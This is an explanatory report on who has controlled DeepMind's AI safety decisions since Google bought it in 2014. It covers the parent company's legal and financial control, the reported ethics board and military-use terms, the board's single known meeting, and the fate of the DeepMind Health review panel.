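# DeepMind's attempts at independence from Google and who controls its AI safety decisions

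## What was DeepMind, and how can a parent company control a laboratory it owns?

DeepMind was an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. The laboratory became known for programs that learned to play games. DQN learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and AlphaGo later beat champions at the board game Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, followed in 2020. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own deep-learning research team, to form Google DeepMind, which now builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

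The founders saw games as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Few researchers took that aim seriously at the time, and DeepMind (2019) later recalled being a "tiny start-up working in a very unfashionable area". Google DeepMind still says on its website that its goal is AGI, which it expects to drive one of the greatest transformations in history.

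Google, the search and advertising company, has been the main subsidiary of the holding company Alphabet since 2015, and Sundar Pichai has led both since December 2019. Google Brain, an AI laboratory, began in 2011 inside X, Google's workshop for speculative projects. In 2017 its researchers invented the Transformer, the neural network design used in almost all of today's language models. Google therefore had a second strong AI laboratory throughout its negotiations with DeepMind's founders, which must have limited how much the founders could ask for.

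One reason to think this kind of research needs special oversight is that it could be dangerous. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* recounts that Legg spoke candidly about the risks of AI in a 2011 interview with the online forum Less Wrong. He also thought time was short. At the end of 2011, he put the most likely date for human-level AGI at 2025 and the average of his forecast at 2028, barring something on the scale of a nuclear war. Another reason is generality. Ownership matters more for a program that can do almost anything than for one that only folds proteins, because the owner has far more uses to choose from and the people who built it may have no say. Sebastian Mallaby, Demis Hassabis's biographer, compares Hassabis to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who created the atom bomb but could not control its use. DeepMind's founders concluded that no single corporation should have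 sole control of AGI, but they then sold their company to Google.

### What a sole shareholder can do

A subsidiary is legally a separate person, and its directors owe their duties to it, not to its parent company. But its shareholders choose those directors. Under UK company law, shareholders can remove a director with a simple majority of votes and rewrite the company's constitution with three quarters. A parent that holds every vote can do either whenever it likes.

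The UK company behind the laboratory, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has issued one share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny and one vote, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. DeepMind Holdings Limited is therefore the only shareholder, and Alphabet is the ultimate owner. Companies House, the UK's official register, lists DeepMind Holdings in *Persons with significant control* as holding at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. Until November 2019, the register listed Alphabet itself instead.

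The UK company's two directors during 2024 were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom is a founder. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind throughout that year but had no seat on the UK company's board, so his title was a management post that gave him no vote over the company's affairs. Bohan was still approving the company's filings on 28 July 2026, according to the government's register of payment practices (*Published reports*, 2026). About a week later, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive.

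The directors' legal duty also does little to constrain the parent. UK law tells directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders, while having regard to employees, customers and the community. When there is only one shareholder, this is close to a duty to serve the owner. A company may adopt other purposes, such as a public mission, but it would do so in a document that the shareholder controls.

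The parent also has a more everyday form of control through money. DeepMind Technologies Limited had a turnover of £1,325 million in 2024, all of it paid by other Alphabet companies for research and development. The fees include a margin, so the laboratory reported a profit of £174 million despite having no outside customers. Google LLC has promised in writing to support the company, for at least twelve months at a time. In earlier years, DeepMind borrowed from its owner. BNN Bloomberg, in *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes On Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, found an £883 million loan from the owner falling due after the 2018 accounts. Google then waived a loan of £1.1 billion in 2019, as Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*. The waiver shows how much the laboratory's solvency depended on its owner's goodwill.

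A parent company can move intellectual property within its group just as easily. DeepMind "distributed intellectual property assets" to another company in the group on 31 October 2019, according to a line from its 2019 filing quoted in City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. The newspaper connects the transfer with Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business. The filing put the book value of the assets at nil, so the accounts don't show what they were worth.

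Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Google makes its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). DeepMind Technologies Limited spends over a billion pounds a year on AI research, but at the end of 2024 it owned furniture and fixtures worth £176,000 and information technology equipment that had cost £709,000 and been written down to zero. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* states that other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce. If the founders had left with the UK company in 2024, they would have taken no employees and little equipment of any value.

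Google's ownership gives it the power to decide, but doesn't prove that it made any particular decision. Many parent companies leave their laboratories alone for years. DeepMind's directors write that they delegate day-to-day operational decisions to management. Management informs the Alphabet board about research collaborations and compliance, and DeepMind's directors receive the same information. The people who actually decide are therefore probably not the formal board.

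### What can hold a parent back

A laboratory that wants to limit its owner's control can get a contractual promise from the owner, set up a legal structure that gives outsiders votes, or rely on its leaders' personal influence. These options differ mainly in who can enforce them.

When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics board. A contractual promise of that kind binds the company that makes it, and the other party can sue to enforce it. In English law, outsiders, including the public the promise is supposed to protect, can enforce it only where the contract gives them that right. If the other party is the subsidiary, its directors would have to bring the case, and the parent can replace them first. If the founders are personally the other party, they would be suing their employer, and a court would struggle to put a figure on what they lost because a committee never met.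 The parties can also agree to drop the promise without asking anyone else. A published pledge is weaker still, since it normally has no other party who could enforce it.

Outside votes are a much stronger limit, because the parent needs them to act. Suppose a company's constitution requires independent directors to consent before the company sells a technology to an army. The directors can enforce the rule by voting no, and if management goes ahead anyway, they can ask a court to stop the sale without having to prove a loss. The parent cannot repeal the rule alone if the constitution also protects it against amendment. The strength of this limit explains why the founders spent years on the legal form of their company.

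Voting rights in a company give outsiders control only over what that company has. By 2024, DeepMind Technologies Limited got its staff, chips and income from elsewhere in Alphabet, so outside votes over that company alone would have controlled very little. A structure meant to bind Google would also have needed long-term contracts for money and computing power, and a way for the outsiders to find out what was going on.

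Leaders can enforce their personal influence only by resigning or letting it be known that they might. This threat is effective when others would leave with them. Alphabet has reason to take it seriously, because DeepMind lists retaining talent among its main business risks. But the threat works best if leaders don't carry it out, since anyone who leaves gives up whatever influence they had. A parent company that sees the threat coming also has time to reduce its dependence on the person making it.

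Hassabis's change of role in August 2026 shows how little protection a title gives. He became chairman, and Pichai appointed no new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. One engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Another called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. It may keep both, but that would be Google's choice, since no vote or contract on the public record requires it.

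### The decisions at stake

"Control" is too vague to trace through twelve years of company history, so this report follows the four decisions that matter most for AI safety: what the laboratory trains, what it releases, what uses it allows, and whom its safety staff report to.

The training decision comes first and determines which risks arise. It covers which models the laboratory builds, which abilities it pushes and how many chips each project gets. The release decision covers who may use a finished model, after which tests, and whether anyone can hold it back. Permitted uses are a separate decision, because a model that is safe enough for the public may still go to a customer whose purposes its builders reject. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, over the objections of some of its own researchers. The reporting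 line for safety staff determines who sets their budget, who hears their bad news first and who can overrule them.

A laboratory can keep control of one of these decisions and lose control of another, because its parent influences each by a different means. Training depends on computers that Google supplies. Release depends largely on Google's products, through which most people use the models. Permitted uses depend on contracts that Google signs with customers. Reporting lines depend on the employer, which is Google or a sister company. Hassabis could in principle have had the final say over a research programme but not over a defence contract.

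### How anyone knows

The different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Company posts show what a company wanted people to believe at a given time, but only if the posts can be dated. Google DeepMind's web page about its own history is undated, and it still described Hassabis as chief executive after he had given up the post.

Filings are more dependable, because directors sign them and an outside auditor checks the UK accounts. They show clearly who owns the laboratory but almost nothing about who controls it. The 2024 accounts describe the merger with Google Brain, the largest reorganisation in the laboratory's history, as an "internal alignment of priorities" that had no impact on the company's operations. That may well be accurate for a legal entity that sold research to its sister companies both before and after the merger, but it doesn't show who chose the research. UK rules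 also excuse the company from disclosing its dealings with other wholly owned Alphabet subsidiaries, which would be the most useful ones to see. Alphabet's American filings combine the laboratory's accounts with those of the whole group.

In August 2019, during the talks about independence, a company called DeepMind Labs Limited was registered under Alphabet's control. Menna's *DeepMind Labs Limited* reproduces the register entry, which lists dates, owners and a director, but the company's purpose is unknown.

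Journalists fill part of this gap with anonymous sources. Nolan drew on three current employees and one former employee of an organisation of about 6,000 people. Such sources can describe things that no filing would contain, but they may be unhappier than their colleagues or further from the decision than they think, and readers cannot check. The spokesperson who contradicts them is not neutral either. An insider's report of an event, such as a changed reporting line, deserves more weight than the same insider's explanation of why it happened.

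Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the richest source on the negotiations with Google. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with rivals, mentors, business partners and his estranged co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. No other outsider has published anything with comparable access to Hassabis. The drawback is that Hassabis is both the book's main source and its hero, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". Hassabis was also still running the laboratory for Google when he gave those interviews, and he was describing negotiations he had lost.

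## What did Google promise when it bought DeepMind in 2014?

Google has never published the terms on which it bought DeepMind. News of the ethics board leaked on the day the sale became public. The other reported terms came out over the next eleven years, mostly through journalists citing anonymous sources.

### How the founders came to sell

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, wanted to buy into DeepMind after seeing its program play Atari games, according to *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues. Elon Musk, an early investor, may have prompted Page's interest by bragging about his stake, according to *Book review*, a Less Wrong post about Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were trying to acquire DeepMind.

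Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to stop its technology becoming dangerous. He changed his mind because of how much companies would pay for researchers. Late in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students put themselves up for auction. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. DeepMind had started with £2 million from investors and could not compete for staff at such prices.

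Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed money. The Less Wrong reviewer understands from Mallaby that funding had become uncomfortably tight. Peter Thiel, who had put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, would invest no more by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. But Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Both may be right, since a company can have enough cash for its current staff and still be unable to match Google's pay. This matters because a seller who can refuse a deal can insist on conditions. DeepMind's founders could probably have refused to sell in 2013, but probably not for many more years.

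Metz and colleagues report that DeepMind's founders insisted on two conditions: nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board, according to the Less Wrong review. He later told The New York Times that his goal was to reduce the harms of AI without pausing its development, and a supervisory board suits that aim. His bargaining position depended on having two rich bidders. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook refused the conditions, so the founders gave up a bigger payout than Google's by insisting on them.

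Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who invested early in DeepMind, gave a similar account to The Guardian in January 2017. He said Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", and that DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He said this was to the best of his knowledge, as he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations". An investor would normally learn what the bidders offered for his shares, so his account of the offers is more reliable than his account of the founders' motives.

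Other sources support his claim that Facebook offered more money. Fortune, summarising a 2026 interview with Hassabis, also refers to a higher offer from Meta, as Facebook is now called. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate, appears to be the one exception. It cites analysts in the Financial Times who thought that Google had offered better terms than Facebook. "Terms" can include more than price, so the accounts need not conflict.

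The founders' motive for choosing Google is less certain. In the Less Wrong reviewer's reading of Mallaby, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. He had also talked to Zuckerberg and concluded that Zuckerberg considered AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis turned down a bid from Musk too, possibly because Musk might not have raised enough money. The ethics board was therefore one reason among several, so the gap between the two offers doesn't measure how much the founders gave up for safety.

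### What Google paid

The reported prices differ partly because some are in pounds and others in dollars. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) converted $500 million to £302 million the day after the announcement. At that rate, the £400 million reported by The Guardian is about $660 million, close to the $650 million reported by The New York Times. The lowest figure in the press was $400 million. Someone may have mistaken pounds for dollars, or dollars for pounds, but this is a guess.

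A company filing gives a firmer limit on how much cash Google paid. Google (2014) told American regulators that it spent about $483 million in cash in the first quarter of that year on all its acquisitions other than Nest, a thermostat maker. The filing doesn't name DeepMind, but if the sale closed in that quarter, the cash Google counted as DeepMind's purchase price was at most about $483 million, which is less than most of the press figures.

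Payments for staying on could explain the rest. Hodson, who puts the price at $600 million, reports that the founders and early employees were still waiting in 2019 for their "earn-out", when they could leave with their money from the sale. He estimates Hassabis's stock at about £100 million. American accounting rules generally treat money that depends on someone staying in the job as pay, not as part of the purchase price. On this reading, the founders received much of their money only if they kept working for Google.

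### The ethics board

The ethics board is the best documented of the terms, and Google certainly promised some kind of board. The Information reported on 26 January 2014, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set one up to ensure that nobody abused the technology. Neither company confirmed this when they announced the sale, but senior people at DeepMind later did, and in 2016 Hassabis told reporters that the board had convened.

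The content of Google's promise is much less clear. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* observed at the time that nobody outside knew how the board would be structured, who would sit on it or when anyone would consult it. A blog post quoting Ars Technica, Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority To Determine How Google Is*, assumed in its headline that the board would have power over Google's own use of AI research. Tallinn described a milder role, saying the board would "oversee and consult" DeepMind's future operations, which leaves open the possibility that its advice could be ignored.

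These descriptions also differ on whom the board would restrain. In Tallinn's account it would oversee DeepMind, while in the blog's headline it would restrain Google. Metz and colleagues describe a narrower task, overseeing AGI, which did not exist in 2014. A board limited to AGI would have had no say over the products and contracts that Google was likely to base on DeepMind's research in the meantime, and the board that eventually met achieved little.

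### The bar on military use

The evidence for a ban on military use is weaker, although several articles state it as fact. Metz and colleagues write that the founders insisted on it, that Facebook refused and that DeepMind then sold to Google. Their account implies that Google accepted, but they quote no document or named person. TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had extracted a promise that no one would ever use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, but it didn't name a source either.

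The closest thing to confirmation is an interview with Hassabis, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Perrigo said that Hassabis had signed a contract in 2014 saying Google would not use the technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he didn't think so, and explained that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous. He did not dispute that the contract existed. People usually correct a false premise that makes them look bad, so his answer is evidence that it did, but he was replying to a question about compromise, and TIME had condensed the interview.

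The wording of the ban also changes from one article to the next. The New York Times has "military purposes", TIME added surveillance in 2024, and Perrigo's 2025 introduction has "military or weapons purposes". These differences would matter in a dispute, because if the contract banned only weapons, Google could still have sold an army software for translating documents or planning supplies. If it banned every military purpose, it would have ruled out the Pentagon agreement that led to the staff revolt Nolan (2026) describes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

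Another possibility is that the ban was never a separate clause and the founders expected the ethics board to refuse military work. Tallinn gave an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example of why such boards are needed. This arrangement would explain why the 2014 leak concerned the board and the ban surfaced only later, but the sources don't settle the question.

### London, research freedom and computing power

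Hodson writes that Hassabis has always insisted that DeepMind stay in London, and that he spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale. The understanding was that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity, with access to Google's cash and computers but without losing control. Hodson presents this as what Hassabis expected and doesn't cite a contract clause, so both sides may have sincerely expected it without putting it in the contract.

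Google's conduct fits such an understanding, but it is weak evidence of a promise, because Google had its own reasons to leave a productive laboratory alone. DeepMind stayed in London, and Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much, apart from taking over DeepMind's health business. The Less Wrong reviewer found that sources conflict on whether Musk or Google had offered the founders more autonomy in the bidding.

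Unlike the other promises, the promise of computing power was one Google had an interest in keeping, because more computers made DeepMind both more useful to Google and less able to leave. The founders were therefore bargaining for a resource that would reduce the independence they also wanted.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's most important finding is a contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement. According to a person familiar with the transaction, senior barristers in London drafted it, and both parties signed it in the year before the acquisition. It would put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the ethics board's control, and Google could not take over the intellectual property unilaterally. The same person said this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". Another source, close to both companies, said all three founders sat on the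 board.

No one has published the text of the agreement. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about it and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Some such contract plausibly existed, since the board was real and Hodson's source knew the contract's title and who had drafted it. The account of its strength is less reliable because it comes from one anonymous person, who may have favoured DeepMind's side, and it appeared while DeepMind was negotiating with Google over independence.

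The clause's effect depends on how the contract defines AGI and who decides whether a system meets that definition. If Google decides, it can postpone the handover indefinitely by finding that the latest model falls short, but if the board decides, the founders could have claimed control of a very valuable product by declaring it to be AGI. Google's lawyers would surely have noticed that risk, so a clause as strong as the one Hodson's source describes would probably have come with a demanding definition or a way for Google to contest the decision.

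The meaning of "core technology" is just as uncertain. A modern AI system consists of code, trained parameters, data and the computers that run it, and DeepMind owned few of the computers. With control of the code alone, the board could forbid a use, but DeepMind could not run the system elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the board would keep its rights over intellectual property that DeepMind transferred to another Alphabet company, as it did in October 2019. No one has reported who appointed the board's members, whether the founders could outvote Google's representatives, or how the agreement could end.

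The founders spent years trying to negotiate a new legal structure, which suggests that they did not think the agreement on control of AGI was enough. They may have wanted control over more than AGI, or doubted that the agreement would hold.

### Who could have enforced the promises

Hodson writes that "both parties" signed the review agreement, which most likely means Google and DeepMind. Google owned DeepMind from the day of the sale, so it could replace any directors who wanted DeepMind to sue Google. Those directors would also have found it hard to argue that suing the source of all DeepMind's income was good for the company.

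It also matters which Google company signed the promise. CompTrack's company-register page *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists Google Ireland Holdings as a shareholder with no shares, which suggests that an Irish subsidiary once held DeepMind. A promise from that subsidiary would not automatically bind the American company that sells cloud services to governments. Careful lawyers would have required the group's top company to sign or guarantee the promise, and this may have happened.

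DeepMind's former investors might have had standing to sue if the promises were part of the contract in which they sold their shares, but they had little reason to sue. Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, according to Hodson, so they could hardly show a financial loss. Tallinn cared about the ethics board, but by his own account he did not know the details of the negotiations, so he could not easily have enforced the terms.

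That leaves the founders, who would have found the military ban the easiest promise to enforce if they signed personally, assuming English law governed it. English courts will often order a party to stop doing something it has promised not to do, even when the other side has lost no money. They are much more reluctant to order a company to do something that needs continuing cooperation, such as running an ethics board. A judge could perhaps make Google appoint members and call a meeting, but could not make it follow their advice.

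Secrecy weakened all of these routes, because employees and the public could not complain of a breach of terms they did not know. The founders could also agree to change the terms without anyone noticing, and Hassabis's remark that "we've updated things" is at least consistent with that. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, told The Guardian that he could not think of another case in which a small company had set up such a mechanism when a large one bought it. The founders therefore had no precedent to show whether it would work.

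After the founders sold their shares, their remaining leverage came mostly from the personal loyalty of their staff. DeepMind had between 50 and 75 staff at the time, according to the Ars Technica article that Afflictor quotes, so even at the lowest reported price, Google paid more than $5 million per employee. Those employees could resign, and many felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson argues that this gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, which would rather employ the researchers through him than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Good publicity also added to the founders' leverage.

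The earn-outs weakened this threat to resign, since a founder who left early stood to lose a lot of money. One source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' earn-outs by two years. Hodson doubts, probably rightly, that money would have kept Hassabis at Google, but it may have mattered more to the colleagues whose departure would have made the threat serious.

The founders also relied on Page, who had wanted to buy DeepMind and whose father had studied neural networks. Hodson calls Page the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Page could protect DeepMind without a contract, but only while he ran the group. He stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai took over Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis had already been at odds around 2017.

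## What became of the ethics board and the outside reviewers?

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after Google announced its purchase of DeepMind. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, report that it took place in a conference room just outside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX.

Musk was a strange choice of host, because he had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, says he tried to raise money to block the deal and told Hassabis over Skype that Page should not control the future of AI. After the sale, Page agreed to set up a "safety council" with Musk as a member, which is almost certainly the same body. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few people Isaacson doesn't name came to the meeting. Of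 the five known attendees, three worked for Google and none was an ethicist, although DeepMind's founders had insisted on an independent board.

Isaacson calls this the council's "first and only meeting" and reports that Musk thought the council was a sham. No one has published an agenda or minutes, so the reasons for the failure are partly guesswork. The best-documented problem is a conflict of interest, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

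The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a June 2015 email from Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposing a laboratory to create the first general AI. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern it. Musk replied, "Agree on all." About seven weeks later, Musk hosted the board meant to oversee DeepMind. It isn't known whether Page or Hassabis had heard of the plan. Hoffman later joined OpenAI's board, so both outsiders known to have attended, Musk and Hoffman, ended up helping a rival.

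Choosing other guests might not have solved this. In 2015 few people outside Google understood AGI well enough to oversee it and worried about it enough to give up their time. Those few were unusually likely to start their own laboratory. DeepMind would have had good reason not to brief them candidly, and the board couldn't have overseen research it wasn't told about.

### Did the meeting lead to OpenAI?

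The August 2015 date for the SpaceX meeting is more credible than the earlier one implied by Isaacson's account, because it is exact and comes from reporting based on several people who knew about the meeting. Isaacson gives no date and may have arranged his story by theme. In his account, Musk gave up on the council, began hosting dinners about how to counter Google, met President Obama in May 2015 to urge regulation, and then turned to Altman. That order would put the SpaceX meeting before May, early enough that it could have helped to cause the founding of OpenAI. A meeting in August would have come too late to be the original cause, because Altman had written to Musk in May that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first, and Musk had agreed to his plan in June.

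At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an argument in which Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Metz and colleagues date that argument to July 2015, when Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. Isaacson dates it to 2013, which fits Musk's testimony better. The two men argued about AI often, so Page may have called him that more than once.

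The court evidence therefore corrects the timing but reveals little about what happened at the SpaceX meeting. According to The Verge's summary, none of the exhibits released on 29 April 2026 concerns that meeting. The case was about OpenAI's later turn to profit, so neither side needed to prove why DeepMind's board had failed. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

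In an October 2015 email among the exhibits, Altman suggested to Musk a "Safety Board" of the two of them, with three more members to follow, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned to write into the bylaws that such technology needed the board's consent, and to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts. Musk had just sat on a board that, as far as anyone knows, had no such power over DeepMind's releases. That experience could plausibly have shaped the plan, but no one makes the connection in these emails.

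The board also failed to reassure Musk, the outsider who knew it best. In November 2015 he wrote that he wanted the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". According to Digitpatrox, Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, testified that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in the early years. In 2017 Brockman and his colleague Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

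### What DeepMind disclosed about the board

Hassabis mentioned the board when his researchers were still working on Atari games. According to an article quoted by 9to5Google, he was setting it up "inside Google" because people there needed to be aware of the risks. In January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, The Guardian asked him whether he would make any information about the board public. He said it was "progressing very well", but was internal and discussed confidential matters. He added that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members, and that it had done nothing major enough to announce.

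Hassabis's answer is hard to reconcile with Isaacson's claim that the board met only once. DeepMind may have re-formed the board without Musk, or Hassabis may have made a stalled board sound more active than it was. A year later, The Guardian asked whether DeepMind stood by his comment. A spokesperson answered that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that getting them up to speed took a lot of time. It sounds as though DeepMind was still working on the membership three years after the sale, but the reply doesn't confirm that the board met a second time.

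The Guardian had by then asked DeepMind and Google several times about the board. DeepMind would not say who sat on it, what it discussed, or whether it had officially met. Hassabis's reply in 2016 was the only answer on the record. Other companies were more open, including Lucid.AI, a Texas start-up whose six-person ethics board had publicly known members.

Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence, arguing that a board concerned with long-term issues should above all do its work well, even if that made it slow. This is a fair reply to anyone who wanted quick results from a board on AGI, but a weaker defence of secrecy, since publishing a list of members would not have delayed the board's work. The public still knew almost nothing about the board in October 2017, and no decision by the board has become public. Google later relied on internal review bodies of its own.

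DeepMind did create a more visible research unit that month, called DeepMind Ethics & Society. It started with eight full-time staff and planned to have about 25 within a year, according to The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics*. Six outside fellows, including Bostrom, advised it without pay. The unit could study the effects of AI on society, work with university groups and publish its findings, starting in early 2018. Its leaders gave racism in criminal justice algorithms and the ethics of driverless car crashes as examples of topics to study.

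The unit's staff worked in parallel with the people who built DeepMind's products but did not help build them. They could write a paper about a dangerous use of AI, but they had no reported right to inspect or stop a DeepMind project. The Verge suggested that they might study the transparency of companies like DeepMind, which had not been open about its own ethics board.

### DeepMind Health and the Royal Free

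DeepMind's work with British hospitals was a much more thorough test of outside scrutiny, because the reviewers published their findings and Google then took over the business they were reviewing.

Doctors at the Royal Free, a London National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust, approached DeepMind, and the two began working together in July 2015. Their app, Streams, alerted clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that has few early symptoms. It displayed warnings from a standard NHS algorithm and used no machine learning. To test it, the Royal Free transferred identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, covering five years, in October and November 2015. These details come from the outside reviewers' first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

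The Royal Free hospital's first contract for the data, in 2015, was with Google UK Limited rather than DeepMind. DeepMind Technologies did not sign a replacement in its own name until November 2016, after New Scientist criticised the deal in April.

The Verge (2018) reported that the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, ruled the deal illegal in 2017 because no one had properly told patients how the companies would use their medical data. DeepMind admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and its rules on patient data. But the hospital probably bore most of the legal responsibility. The review panel commissioned an opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve, which found that DeepMind had only processed data on the Royal Free's behalf and had not broken its agreements with the hospital or breached confidence.

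### What the review panel could do

DeepMind announced the panel together with DeepMind Health in February 2016, two months before the New Scientist article. Later press reports that describe the panel as a response to the controversy therefore have the order wrong, although Suleyman may have expected trouble. He picked the nine members himself, and none of them had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair.

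Members were unpaid, signed no non-disclosure agreement, and could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind required only an annual report from them. It gave them a budget of £50,000 a year, which they could spend on experts of their choice without approval. They overspent by £9,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the difference.

The panel used this freedom well. The security company it hired went into DeepMind's data centre and found eleven weaknesses in the systems, ten of low severity and one of medium. Its lawyers saw the hospital contracts without redactions. In 2017 the panel described its access as "almost unfettered", while DeepMind (2017) called it "full access". Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, later reported that members had questioned their access to information and the power of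 their recommendations, so they may have been less satisfied in private.

The panel could only make recommendations, and it could review only DeepMind. When its lawyers concluded that any breach of data protection law during testing was a matter for the Royal Free, the panel declined to comment further because it had no role in reviewing the hospital. Patients learned from the regulator that the deal was illegal. The reviewers had better access to DeepMind than almost any other outsider, but the most serious failure was outside their remit.

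In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published twelve principles, including privacy, transparency and the avoidance of monopoly, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. The panel also examined how DeepMind Health made money and its relationship with Alphabet. According to TechCrunch, the panel warned that DeepMind might "exert excessive monopoly power" by bundling Streams with the system that supplied its data.

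### How Google took over the health team

DeepMind had repeatedly told the public that it did not share the app's data with Google, and the panel found no sign that it did. The panel's lawyers noted that combining the records with Google's other data would have breached the hospital contracts, but thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears about this.

On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that it was handing the Streams team to Google. Research Professional News reported that the stated reason was to help the app reach more hospitals. This was a plausible business reason, since Google had far more experience running products for large numbers of users. The team stayed in London, and DeepMind kept the health research, such as its work on detecting eye disease and breast cancer.

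Sam Smith of the privacy group MedConfidential told The Verge (2018) that DeepMind had been adamant about not giving data to Google, but "that didn't cover Alphabet giving all of DeepMind Health to Google". The promise concerned data passing between companies. Once the team belonged to Google, its staff could keep handling the same records for the same hospitals without passing them to anyone. The contracts could still forbid Google from combining the records with its other data, but patients could no longer rely on the two companies being separate.

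The panel was dropped in the same reorganisation. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, a spokesperson described it as "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" that no longer suited a global business. Someone close to the situation said in November 2018 that the panel would close. Engadget dates the reported disbanding to April 2019, after Google had talked about restructuring the panel. The spokesperson's explanation is odd, because a business expanding into more countries has more patients to answer to, and Google could have appointed reviewers from those countries.

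### Google's own council, and how the four bodies compare

Google had cancelled another outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, earlier that April, before it had met. Google had announced the council, a group of eight outsiders who would advise it on AI ethics, little more than a week before the cancellation, in late March 2019. More than two thousand employees then signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration.

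| Body | Members | Access to information | Power to block | Publications | Who could dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Google and DeepMind leaders, Musk, Hoffman and others | Unknown | Reportedly over AGI; no known use | None | Probably Google and DeepMind by agreement |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | Eight staff at first, six unpaid fellows | Worked inside DeepMind, apart from product teams | None reported | Research | DeepMind |
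| Health review panel | Nine outsiders, later eight | Broad, including full contracts | None | Two annual reports | DeepMind, later Google |
| Google's advisory council | Eight outsiders | Never met | None | None | Google |

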